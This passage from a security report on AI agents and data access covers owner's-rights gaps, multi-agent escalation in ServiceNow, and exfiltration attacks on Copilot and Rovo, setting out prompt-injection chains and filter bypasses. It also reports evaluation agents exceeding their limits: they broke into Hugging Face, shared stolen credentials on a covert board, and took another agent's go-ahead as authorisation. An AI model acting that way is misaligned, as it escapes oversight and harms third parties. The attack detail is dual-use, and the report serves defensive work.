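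The server now has settings that limit what the assistant can reach, but a developer's connection address has to include them. Supabase recommends using read-only mode and limiting access to one project, and the addresses its dashboard generates include both settings. Without the project setting, the server can access every project in the developer's organisation. Read-only mode would have stopped the assistant from writing the tokens into the ticket. It would not by itself have kept them out of the model's context, and Willison still considered the risk enormous with a read-only connection. Supabase also publishes a second MCP server that connects an application's own users through its ordinary web interface. The company had planned this approach as a way to reuse existing permissions and row-level rules.

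### Functions and views that run as their owner

Auditors can fairly easily find an account with rights to every table. Owner's rights are harder to spot because the extra permissions work through a single function or view and do not appear among the agent's own. Cyera's *Unexpected behavior in Snowflake’s Cortex AI* (2025), a report by a data-security company, describes a legitimate use of owner's rights, in which an administrator lets a colleague run a procedure that deletes old data without giving the colleague a general right to delete everything in the table. With caller's rights, the procedure would fail unless the colleague already had permission to delete those records.

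The same mechanism can undo a restriction by accident. Pawar (2026), in *Upcoming change to ABAC policy evaluation*, gives an example from the data platform Databricks. A table holds 11 records, categorized as sports, concerts or shows. A row filter lets one group of users see only the concerts and another group only the sports. Alice, who has full access, creates a view, a stored query that people can read like a table, with fewer columns than the original table. She then replaces the groups' access to the table with access to the view. Both groups can now see all 11 records, because the database applies the filter to the view's owner, Alice, whom it does not restrict.

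Databricks changed this rule in 2026. Customers could adopt the new behaviour from 28 April, and the company scheduled it to become the default on 27 July. Databricks still uses the view owner's permissions to decide whether a query may open the table, so users need no rights to the table itself. But it now uses the identity of the person running the query to decide which rows to return. In the example, one group would again see only concerts and the other only sports.

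The new rule can also expose data that the old one hid. Under the old rule, a filter that restricted a view's owner also restricted everyone who queried the view. Once the database checks each user separately, anyone the policy doesn't list sees every row. Pawar warns administrators about this and advises them to compare the users who can query each view with those listed in its policies.

For an agent, the benefit depends on whose identity runs the query. If the agent connects under a shared service identity, the filter checks that identity, and the intern and the payroll manager again get the same rows. Caller's rights limit results to what the requester may read only if the query runs under the requester's identity, or if the surrounding software passes on that identity in a form the database can verify.

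Snowflake offers a similar choice for small web apps built with the Streamlit toolkit. These apps run with their owner's privileges by default. Since 1 June 2026, Snowflake (2026) has let developers configure some to use a limited set of the viewer's privileges instead.

The rights can also differ between the tools of one agent. According to Snowflake's *Access control and authentication*, a role needs permission to use each stored procedure that serves as a custom tool. The procedure then runs with owner's or caller's rights, depending on how its author defined it. To find the agent's full reach, an administrator has to combine what all the tools can read, each under its own identity:

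reach = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

Here Rᵢ is the set of items that tool i can read, and ∪ means that an item counts once even if several tools can read it. Suppose the ticket agent has a query tool that runs with the team leader's rights, which cover 500 tickets and 500 customer records. Someone then adds a search tool whose owner can read all 200,000 customer records. The agent can now reach 200,500 items (500 tickets and 200,000 records), but the team leader may open only 1,000 of them. An administrator who counted only the permissions of the agent's role would miss the other 199,500.

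### Masked salaries in Cortex Search

Cyera found a gap of this kind in Cortex Search, a Snowflake service that builds a search index over text in a customer's tables, often so that a chatbot can retrieve passages from it. The test used a table of salaries with a masking policy, a rule that shows the real values to administrators and asterisks to everyone else. An administrator created a search service over the table under ACCOUNTADMIN, a role with full access to the account's data, and gave an analyst permission to use the service. The analyst saw masked salaries when querying the table directly, but Cortex Search returned the real values in plain text.

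This exposure doesn't require injection. The analyst ran an ordinary search, no outsider contributed text, and no model had to follow an attacker's instructions. An employee could find the figures by accident while searching for something else.

Snowflake checked that the analyst had permission to use the search service, and the analyst did. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Search*, a caller needs the USAGE privilege only on the service and on the database and schema that contain it, and the search runs with owner's rights. Snowflake therefore checked the masking policy against the owner, who was entitled to the real figures, but not against the analyst.

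This happens partly because the service reads the table in advance. It queries the source data, stores the results as its own copy, and refreshes that copy as the source changes. If the owner's role gives access to real salaries, the copy contains those instead of the asterisks the analyst would see in the table. Cyera therefore advises owners to treat permission to use the service as permission to read everything in it. It also recommends creating the service under a role with few rights and leaving sensitive columns out.

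An injection would let more people exploit the gap. Suppose the analyst's chat agent has this search as a tool, and the analyst asks it to summarise a supplier's document that contains a payload. The payload could then make the model retrieve salaries that the analyst cannot see in the table. The supplier would not need a Snowflake account, but would still need an egress channel to get the figures out of the company.

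Cyera sells software for finding and protecting sensitive data, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but Snowflake's documentation confirms Cyera's central point about owner's rights. Cyera describes the problem as a misconfiguration that administrators can avoid. Snowflake first responded by explaining the consequences of owner's rights more clearly in its documentation, and it planned to add warnings for administrators and to offer caller's rights for some uses.

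On 17 November 2026, more than eighteen months after the report, Snowflake released a public preview of a setting that makes a search service apply the masking and row access policies on its source table, according to the company's *All release notes*. When the setting is on, search results show only what each caller is allowed to see.

The setting's limits leave many services unchanged. According to Snowflake's *CREATE CORTEX SEARCH SERVICE*, it is off by default, requires a primary key (one or more columns that together identify each row uniquely), and works only for searches through two particular SQL functions. Snowflake's introductory example of querying a service from an application instead uses a Python interface, which the inherited policies do not cover. A company that switched the setting on but left its chatbot on the Python interface would still have the gap that Cyera found.

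### Indexes that leave the access rules behind

Cortex Search copies tables that are already in Snowflake. Other indexes copy documents from a separate system, such as SharePoint, Microsoft's store for shared files. A file's list of permitted readers is not part of its text, so an indexer with access to every file can store all the text without the lists. To restore the restriction, someone has to copy the lists into the index and apply them to each search.

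An older Snowflake connector for SharePoint, since replaced, leaves the second of these steps to the application. Snowflake explains that a developer can restrict results to the documents a particular person may open by adding a filter with that person's user ID or email address to the query. The index holds the information needed for this check, but the check happens only if the query includes the filter. Ordinary code has to add the filter, because if the model writes it, a payload can influence whose documents come back.

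Some search products have no such control of their own. A Databricks employee who posts as iyashk-DB wrote on the company's community forum that its Vector Search does not support row- or column-level security, so the application has to do the filtering. The employee recommended a separate index for each part of the business rather than one shared index with filters. This firmly separates finance from marketing, for example, but everyone who can search the finance index can still find everything in it. A forum reply is weaker evidence than product documentation, and the product may have changed since.

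Copied permissions can also fall out of date. Salesforce's *Set Data Governance for Unstructured Data Sources (Beta)* describes an option to import permissions along with files from Google Drive or SharePoint. A permission change in the original system can take up to an hour to affect search results. Until then, someone who has lost access to a document can still see its title, address and metadata in the results but cannot open it. A title can reveal a planned acquisition or redundancy, though the exposure may be harmless for most documents.

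Unlike the other indexes, Microsoft's Azure AI Search can check the user's identity as well as the application's role. With document-level permissions in use, it requires both before a document appears in the results. The service can also enforce sensitivity labels, which mark how confidential a document is and who may read it, but Microsoft notes that a changed label reaches the index only at the next successful indexing run. If the indexer runs at 2 a.m. each day and someone tightens a label at 9 a.m., the index applies the old label for another 17 hours, or 41 hours if the next run fails.

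### Agents that sign in as their maker

In Copilot Studio, an employee, whom Microsoft calls the maker, can build an agent and share it with colleagues. The maker can supply their own credentials for a tool that connects the agent to another service. According to Microsoft, the agent then signs in to that service as the maker, no matter who is using the agent. Microsoft warns that users might retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits.

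Some makers want an agent to use their own access when it answers other people's questions. In a forum post from January, Duffy (2026) described an agent that was supposed to answer colleagues' questions with data from ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests. Duffy had read-only access to that data and considered it sufficient for the agent to use the same access. Selecting "maker-provided credentials" in the tool's settings made this work. With this setting, the connected service checks the maker's account, which has permission to read the record. The service receives no sign-in from the colleague who asked, so it doesn't check whether that colleague may see the record.

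An agent can thus show users information they are not allowed to see, even in reply to an innocent question. With a payload, an outsider could direct the same access. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, explains that an agent can in effect reach whatever its maker can. Connectors can extend that reach to mail, files, customer records and source code. Once the maker publishes the agent to a channel such as Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, people with few rights can use the agent's broader access. Maxwell-Stewart describes a general risk and does not name an organisation attacked through a maker's credentials.

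Maxwell-Stewart also states that maker credentials are the default in Copilot Studio. Microsoft's page only partly supports this. By default, Copilot Studio lets makers choose either their own credentials or the user's, which is different from preselecting the maker's. Duffy had to select maker credentials by hand, which suggests that at least one tool did not start with them. The documented risk is that a maker can share their access with every user of an agent without an administrator's approval. Microsoft's default does not show how often makers do this.

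Administrators can now remove the maker's option. A Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company itelio scheduled this control for general release on 25 August 2026 and described it as off by default. When an administrator turns it on for an environment (a separately managed group of agents and data), every tool there immediately switches to the user's credentials. Users have to sign in to the connected services, and the agent can do only what their accounts allow. The control also covers automated workflows that the agent uses as tools.

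Microsoft warns that agents that run on a schedule or in the background will fail under this restriction, because no user is present to sign in. In the ticket example, a nightly job that sorts 10,000 tickets would stop working. Since the restriction applies to whole environments, the company could keep that job in a separate environment, where stored credentials remain available, and apply the restriction to the agents that employees chat with. The nightly job would still read strangers' text with the full rights of whichever account it used.

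## When one compromised step reaches other agents, credentials and machines

A compromised agent with narrow permissions can still affect many systems if it can reach other agents or credentials. It may pass a task to an agent with stronger tools, leave text where another agent will read it, or run on a machine that holds credentials for other systems. An administrator who lists only the first agent's permissions will miss these routes.

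### Enlisting a stronger agent

Now Assist is ServiceNow's set of AI agents for handling IT requests and similar work. Its agents can pass tasks to one another even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. When an agent cannot finish a task alone, a background component called the Orchestrator looks for another that can.

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that an attacker could exploit this feature with a support ticket. Its researcher Aaron Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records in many tables. Costello also created a user with few rights, who could file tickets but not read other people's.

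That user filed a ticket containing a payload. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the payload led that agent to enlist the second one. The second agent read a ticket the attacker could not open and copied its text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email record contents to an outside address.

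Both agents ran with the rights of the person who started the interaction, which is the default in Now Assist. That person was the administrator, so the database allowed the agents' requests. The attacker's lack of rights made no difference, because none of the access checks depended on who had written the text.

The agents were therefore already running with caller's rights, which would have closed several of the gaps in the previous section but did not help here. The administrator had always had permission to change records, but the ticket-reading agent had no tool for doing so until it could enlist a second agent that had one. To work out what a payload can do, an administrator has to include the tools of every agent that the first agent can enlist.

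Suppose a company has 12 agents in one team and only one can send email. A payload that hijacks any of the 12 could get an email sent. If the company splits them into four separate teams of three, the payload would have to hijack the emailing agent or one of its two teammates.

### Why ServiceNow called this intended

Three default settings made the attack possible. The available language models supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and the other agents could discover each newly published one. Costello told The Hacker News that the result was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" and not a bug in the AI. ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the system was working as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly.

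ServiceNow's description is accurate in the sense that Tymshare's compiler also worked as designed when it overwrote the billing file. It also leaves customers to fix the problem, and according to AppOmni, most users and even administrators do not know that the components behind agent discovery exist.

Customers can limit the problem by running powerful tools, such as those that change records or send email, in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action before it happens. AppOmni found that the attack succeeded only when tools ran without such review. Administrators also need to leave one override setting off, as it is by default. When it is on, any agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those marked for supervision.

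The second limit is to put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task. AppOmni acknowledges that a payload can still misuse the tools within its team, but it cannot bring in agents from other teams. This limit seems the more dependable of the two for bulk work, because nobody is present to review actions during a nightly job, and a person who approves dozens of similar requests a day may stop reading them. AppOmni also recommends continuous monitoring, but it has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells a monitoring product. Changing the settings costs nothing extra.

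### Notes in a shared store

Agents can also influence each other without a direct request, because many systems give several agents a shared memory, such as a folder of notes or a database of earlier results. If one agent writes a payload there, another agent with different tools may read and follow it.

There is little evidence from real systems of how far one compromised step can spread. The best-documented case involves no injection, but it shows in detail how far notes between agents can spread instructions and credentials. In mid-2026 OpenAI was training and testing agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned an internal store of software packages, which they could all reach, into a message board.

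Some of the notes changed what other agents did. One agent was considering whether to run unauthorised code on another company's system. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the board and declined to take part. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents.

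Agents also shared credentials through the board. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an agent that found 14 users' credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in a public dataset. The agent posted them on the board, where agents in later evaluations could use them. Another agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. No one could have predicted this by reviewing that agent's own permissions, because it got the credential from a note on the board.

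Deleting the notes did not undo their effects. OpenAI's staff took the package store offline on 5 July and later rebuilt it, which also wiped the board, but the agents had created a new board by 8 July. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access there.

A company can reduce this kind of spread by giving each job its own memory and deleting it when the job ends. The agents then lose whatever earlier jobs learned, which may matter for a job that tracks complaints over several weeks. If the company keeps a shared memory for such jobs, it should at least keep credentials out of it. If a credential does turn up there, the company should revoke it as well as delete the note containing it.

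### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's own systems. Both companies believe the agents were looking for solutions to the evaluation's tasks. A malicious dataset exploited ordinary code-execution flaws in a worker that processed uploaded datasets. This was not a prompt injection, because the attack did not depend on any model following instructions in the dataset. *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem* (Callahan, 2026) likewise traces the breach to the way the platform loaded data.

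The intrusion is still a useful comparison because the attackers' code ended up on a Hugging Face worker. An attacker who hijacks an agent that can only call a fixed list of tools gets the use of those tools. But many data agents write and run their own programs, and in the tests described earlier, planted content sometimes ended up in those programs. A payload that gets this far is in much the same position as the code on the worker, and its reach depends on what the machine running it holds and can connect to.

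TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an independent finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from a period of four and a half days, including preparations outside Hugging Face. Most of the actions failed, as Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but an attacker that can try thousands of routes with little effort needs only a few to work.

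### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face's workers run in pods, which are isolated units that each hold one or a few programs. A cluster is a group of machines that host pods under one control program. The agents started in a single pod. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator or machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) reviews the timeline and finds that nearly every step after the first foothold used a valid credential or an existing permission rather than another software flaw. The table combines that analysis with the other published accounts.

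| What the agents obtained | What it gave them | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A password in the worker's settings | An internal database | Keeping passwords off the worker |
| The host machine's cloud credentials | The machine's identity within the cluster | Blocking pods from fetching them |
| A storage program's right to start pods anywhere in the cluster | Full control of a node, then a foothold on eleven | A narrower right, and a rule against pods that can control their host |
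| A connector credential shared between clusters | Administrator rights beyond the first cluster | A separate credential for each cluster |
| A key for signing identity tokens | The ability to create valid logins | A separate service that signs tokens and never releases the key |
| A key for the company's private network | Protected code repositories, from an outside machine | Keeping the key out of any store a worker can reach |

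One agent, running on a different worker, obtained the same kind of machine credentials and could read information about its own node and pod, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The agents that got further had used a machine's identity to obtain fresh credentials for the storage program, whose rights covered the whole cluster. A test that only tried the machine's own permissions would have missed this weakness.

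The shared connector credential did the most to spread the damage between clusters. A provisioning error had put its account in a group with full administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by trackr.live, describes administrator access to two clusters within one second. OpenAI's report instead describes administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and access to a highly privileged pod in another. In both accounts, access to one cluster led to access to others.

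The private-network key also let the agents bypass a defence that should have been independent. Hugging Face had restricted access to its code repositories by network location, but the agents used the key to connect an outside machine to the private network, where access was permitted.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, although the agents still read one stored object containing 136 keys. The agents also gained permission to change source code and opened a proposed change. The change never reached a release, and trackr.live attributes this to a rule that checked edits to the build scripts at execution time.

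### What the intrusion exposed

Hugging Face published its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it had established whether the intrusion had affected customer data. By 27 July it had found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test's challenges and solutions, and had read records of search queries to the dataset server. The company found no other affected customer models, datasets or packages.

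The five datasets were only the customer content that interested the agents. The agents had also read an internal database, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud services and the company's messaging platform. An attacker looking for any customer files could have tried to use the same access to find them. The blast radius, as defined earlier, was therefore much larger than the loss. Much of the output left through Hugging Face's own interface and through public datasets on the platform, where the agents could collect it.

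These accounts come mainly from the two companies involved, although OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. They are little evidence of how often such an attack will occur. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their abilities, and most document pipelines will never face an attacker like this one. But the permissions were ordinary, and a human intruder with enough time could have used them just as well.

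### The repairs

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that let the dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on which pods its clusters will accept. During the attack, its monitoring had connected the warning signs but had not raised the alert's severity or called the staff on duty. The company changed its alerting to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

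Hugging Face later addressed the spread by blocking pods throughout the cluster from reaching the service that issues machine credentials, according to noze. Callahan says the company also rebuilt the affected cluster from scratch and replaced the shared connector credential with a separate one for each cluster.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security officers reviewed, lists mass credential replacement and immutable infrastructure among the measures that worked. Immutable infrastructure means replacing machines with fresh copies instead of repairing them. This removes anything an intruder has left on a machine, but a stolen credential still works until someone revokes it.

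### Why a worker should hold no reusable credentials

A worker that handles hostile input should hold no credential that is valid anywhere else. The reason is that credentials often lead to more credentials. Let K₀ be the set that hostile code finds on the worker. It can use those to read further stores, which may contain others:

Kᵢ₊₁ = Kᵢ ∪ (credentials readable with Kᵢ)

The process ends when a step adds nothing new, and the worker's reach is everything that the final set opens.

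In the ticket example, suppose the company adds a worker that extracts text from attachments, and an engineer saves the database password in the worker's settings. K₀ contains one credential. The database holds 40 access tokens, so K₁ contains 41. If one of those tokens opens a store with 60 more keys, K₂ contains 101. Emptying that store would cut the total from 101 to 41, while removing the password from the worker would cut it to zero, provided the worker has no other route to the database. Removing the password also requires changing only one machine, whereas the company may not know every store that a chain of credentials could reach.

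Short token lifetimes give limited protection against an automated attacker. The tokens that the agents obtained for the storage program were valid for 24 hours, according to trackr.live, and the agents reached several clusters in under 13 hours. A signing key is worse to lose than a token, because whoever holds it can keep creating new tokens. Even after the company replaces the key, other services may accept tokens signed with the old one until they update their stored list of trusted keys.

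Keeping the signing key in a separate service prevents a compromised program from stealing it, but if the program is allowed to have anything signed, it can still get the same false tokens. For this reason, trackr.live recommends that the service check who each token is for, what it permits and how long it lasts before signing it.

### Building an isolated worker

The worker that extracts text from attachments needs no database password, cloud account or network connection. A trusted program outside it can fetch the attachment, hand it over, collect the extracted text from a fixed location, and check the text's size and format. If an attachment exploits a flaw in the extraction software, the hostile code has access to one attachment and no credentials.

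That depends on the code staying inside the worker. Ordinary containers on the same machine share its operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let code in one container take over the machine and everything else running there. A small virtual machine has its own kernel and gives a stronger boundary. After the July incident, OpenAI required this kind of isolation for the workloads in its research environment and at first denied them all outbound network access. Processing hostile input on separate machines from important services limits the damage further, because code that escapes a worker then reaches only other workers.

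A worker without credentials can still put the documents it processes at risk. If one worker handles 500 attachments in turn, hostile code in the first may be able to read or alter the other 499. Starting a fresh worker for each attachment removes that exposure but takes longer. If each worker takes two seconds to start, 10,000 attachments would add about five and a half hours of machine time, though the company could run many workers in parallel. The company could instead use a separate worker for each customer's attachments, so that a hostile file shares a worker only with its sender's other files.

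### Machine credentials and separate clusters

Removing passwords from a worker's settings doesn't remove the machine's own credentials. Cloud providers run a metadata service that gives programs information about the machine they are running on, including temporary credentials in the machine's name. This saves engineers from storing passwords on the machine, but hostile code in the worker may be able to request the same credentials.

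An administrator can block pods from contacting this service while leaving it available to the software that manages the machine. Some ordinary programs use the service, for instance to read files from cloud storage, and will fail until someone gives them their own identity with narrower permissions. The block can't replace isolation, because hostile code that takes control of the machine can make requests as the machine.

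Separate credentials for each cluster limit the damage when the other measures fail. If a company uses one administrator credential for five clusters, its theft exposes all five, whereas the theft of a credential valid on only one cluster exposes just that cluster. This benefit disappears if the compromised cluster's secret store also contains the credentials for the other four, as it might if a deployment tool there manages them all. An administrator therefore has to check where each credential is stored as well as where it is valid.

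## How data leaves the system, and how those channels are closed

A payload that makes an agent read 200,000 customer records breaches confidentiality only if a record, or something derived from one, reaches a person with no right to see it. Suppose the agent writes a summary to a page that only the team leader can open, and the team leader is allowed to see every record behind it. The payload may have corrupted the summary, but nobody has learned anything they shouldn't. If the agent sends the same summary to a customer, it leaks information from other customers' records.

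The wrong recipient can also be a colleague, as in the earlier case of salaries in a manager's summary. An outsider usually has a harder task, because the payload must get the data through an egress channel to somewhere the outsider can read it.

### The kinds of channel

Messages are the most obvious channel. An agent with tools for email, chat or calendar invitations can send text to any recipient those tools accept. Administrators usually know about these tools because someone had to connect them.

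A tool that opens any web address the model composes can send data out as well as retrieve it. To fetch a page, the tool sends the page's address to a server, and the address can contain other text, such as a search term. Whoever runs the server can read the full address in its logs.

Links and images can send data out of the system even when the model has no tools. Many chat programs display a model's text as a formatted page. The browser requests a link's address when the reader clicks it, but it normally requests an image as soon as the page displays. If the image's address contains private text, the request sends that text to the image's server.

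An attacker can also collect data from records that outsiders can read, such as the attacker's own support ticket in the Supabase demonstration. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read both issues filed by strangers and private code repositories, and could publish proposed changes. A network monitor would show only ordinary traffic to GitHub.

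The format of an output limits how much data it can carry. A field with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits each time the agent sets it, so a ticket status with four settings carries at most 2 bits. A free-text reply of 500 characters, at 8 bits per character, can carry up to 4,000 bits, which is enough for a customer's name, address and account number. Outputs that outsiders can read can carry very little stolen data if they use fixed choices instead of free text.

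### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. It uses the signed-in employee's permissions, so it does not have the excess access of a shared service identity. Researchers have still found several ways to extract data from it, which they disclosed under three names. The table gives each flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

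| Disclosure | What the victim had to do | How data left | CVSS | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Ask Copilot a question | Image address, relayed by a Microsoft service | 9.3 | Before disclosure |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Click a link | Image address, relayed by Bing | 6.5 | Before disclosure |
| ReLeak, December 2026: images | Ask Copilot a question | Image address, relayed by Bing | Unconfirmed | 15 November 2026 |
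| ReLeak: generated files | Ask Copilot a question | Link in a file, opened by Microsoft's servers | Unconfirmed | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak: code | Ask Copilot a question | Direct connection from Copilot's code interpreter | 8.6 | 17 September 2026 |

Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). "Zero-click" means that the victim had to use Copilot but did not have to open the attacker's email or click anything in it.

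Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the email could come from any outside address. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the email along with internal material. The model then followed the payload's instructions and placed sensitive text from its context in an image URL. That context could include the chat history and anything Copilot had retrieved from the employee's mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats.

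*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack as a chain of bypasses. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected prompts. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed some ways of writing them. The last obstacle was a content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load images from. The policy allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the browser contacted that service, which passed the data to the attacker.

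Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data that the source should not be able to influence. Copilot's access checks passed because the employee was allowed to see everything Copilot read. As far as the researchers knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft confirmed that the attack had affected no customers.

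### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search that the security company Varonis found. The attacker put a query in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and clicking the link submitted the query as if the employee had typed it. Unlike in indirect injection, the attacker's words arrived as the user's own request, so treating documents with more suspicion would not have helped.

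The attack could reach any emails, calendar entries and indexed files that the employee had permission to open. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that a mailbox may also hold security codes and password-reset links that are still valid. An attacker who stole one of those could get into another account that Copilot itself could not open.

A Microsoft safeguard turned images in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. The browser's content security policy allowed the request because the image address pointed to Bing. Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address from its own servers, where the browser's policy did not apply.

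Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, classifies the flaw as command injection. Microsoft rated it critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the lower score to the click the attack required. Some coverage reported a score of 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web found 6.5 there too. Neither score reflects how much a particular employee can read, which may matter more to their employer. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and found no evidence of malicious use.

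### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the former Aim team that found EchoLeak. According to the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), each attack began with an email that the employee did not have to open, and Copilot again read only private data that the employee had permission to access.

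One of the attacks sent data through an image address and Bing, as SearchLeak had, but without a click. Another made Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's servers opened the link while processing the file, one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file. No browser policy could have stopped this, because the request did not come from a browser.

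The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in an isolated environment. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic can enter or leave this environment, but the researchers broke the isolation and sent data out directly. Microsoft raised the flaw's severity score from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents built with Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, though Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected them.

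The team reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed all three on its own servers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) dates the Bing fix to 15 November. That fix came 87 to 109 days after the report, although SearchLeak had already shown in June that Bing could relay data.

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. Customers would have had trouble detecting an attack themselves, because the requests went through Microsoft's own services. In EchoLeak at least, the payload could also stop Copilot from citing the malicious email. Microsoft is in a better position to look for attacks because it runs the servers.

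Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial reason to be pessimistic, but the sequence of flaws supports much of the complaint. Microsoft's fixes closed particular routes while new Copilot abilities, such as writing files and running code, opened others.

Correct permissions did not prevent any of these exposures. Even if every employee had had exactly the access they needed, an attacker could still have taken whatever the targeted employee could read. Narrower access would have reduced the loss, which is why Varonis recommends it.

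### A web-search setting that left a channel open

Rovo is an AI agent that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. In August 2026, the security company PromptArmor reported in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* that a payload could make Rovo send out data from both. In the demonstration, a user uploads a file containing a payload and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo then opens an address on the attacker's website with the contents of tickets and documents attached. It does not ask the user for approval, and the chat later shows only the suggested ticket updates.

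The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting did not remove Rovo's separate tool for opening search results. An administrator could reasonably have assumed that the setting blocked all of Rovo's access to the web. They could have tested this by asking Rovo to open a page on a server the company controls and checking whether a request arrived.

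The tool would also have been safer if ordinary code had refused any address that the model had composed or altered. Rovo could still have opened addresses typed by the user or returned by a search, but it could not have attached ticket text to them. PromptArmor also found a second channel, which would have had to be closed separately, in that Rovo displayed images from addresses in the model's output.

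The payload could reach anything Rovo could read in Atlassian's products or through connections to other services. PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on 23 May, received a case number and heard nothing more for over two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. The report describes a demonstration and does not identify any real victims.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test for whether an attacker can trick an agent into sending out private data. The agent is at risk if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, though not necessarily other attacks.

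| What the company removes | What this prevents | What can still go wrong | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Theft of private data | Spam, or damage to anything the agent can change | Answering questions from company mail or customer records |
| Untrusted content | Injection by outsiders | Ordinary mistakes, and misuse by insiders | Sorting support tickets, reading CVs or outside email |
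| External communication | Delivery of data to an outsider | False answers, and altered or deleted records | Replying to customers, browsing the web |

For the nightly ticket job, the third row is the most practical. The job must read strangers' text and needs some customer data to judge urgency, but it does not need to contact anyone outside the company. Removing external communication would not stop a payload from marking every urgent ticket as trivial, or from deleting tickets if the agent has permission to do so.

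The test is reliable only if the inventory behind it is complete. Copilot did not need an email tool in any of the attacks above, so an administrator who checked only its list of tools might have concluded that it could not communicate externally. Untrusted content is just as easy to miss. For example, a folder of internal reports can seem safe even though an agent wrote them from customers' messages.

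Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Slack. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel the data left through. Willison warns that vendors cannot do this for people who choose and connect tools from different vendors themselves. One tool may provide access to private data while another provides a way to send it out, and neither vendor sees the full combination.

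### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta built on Willison's test in October 2025 with its "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

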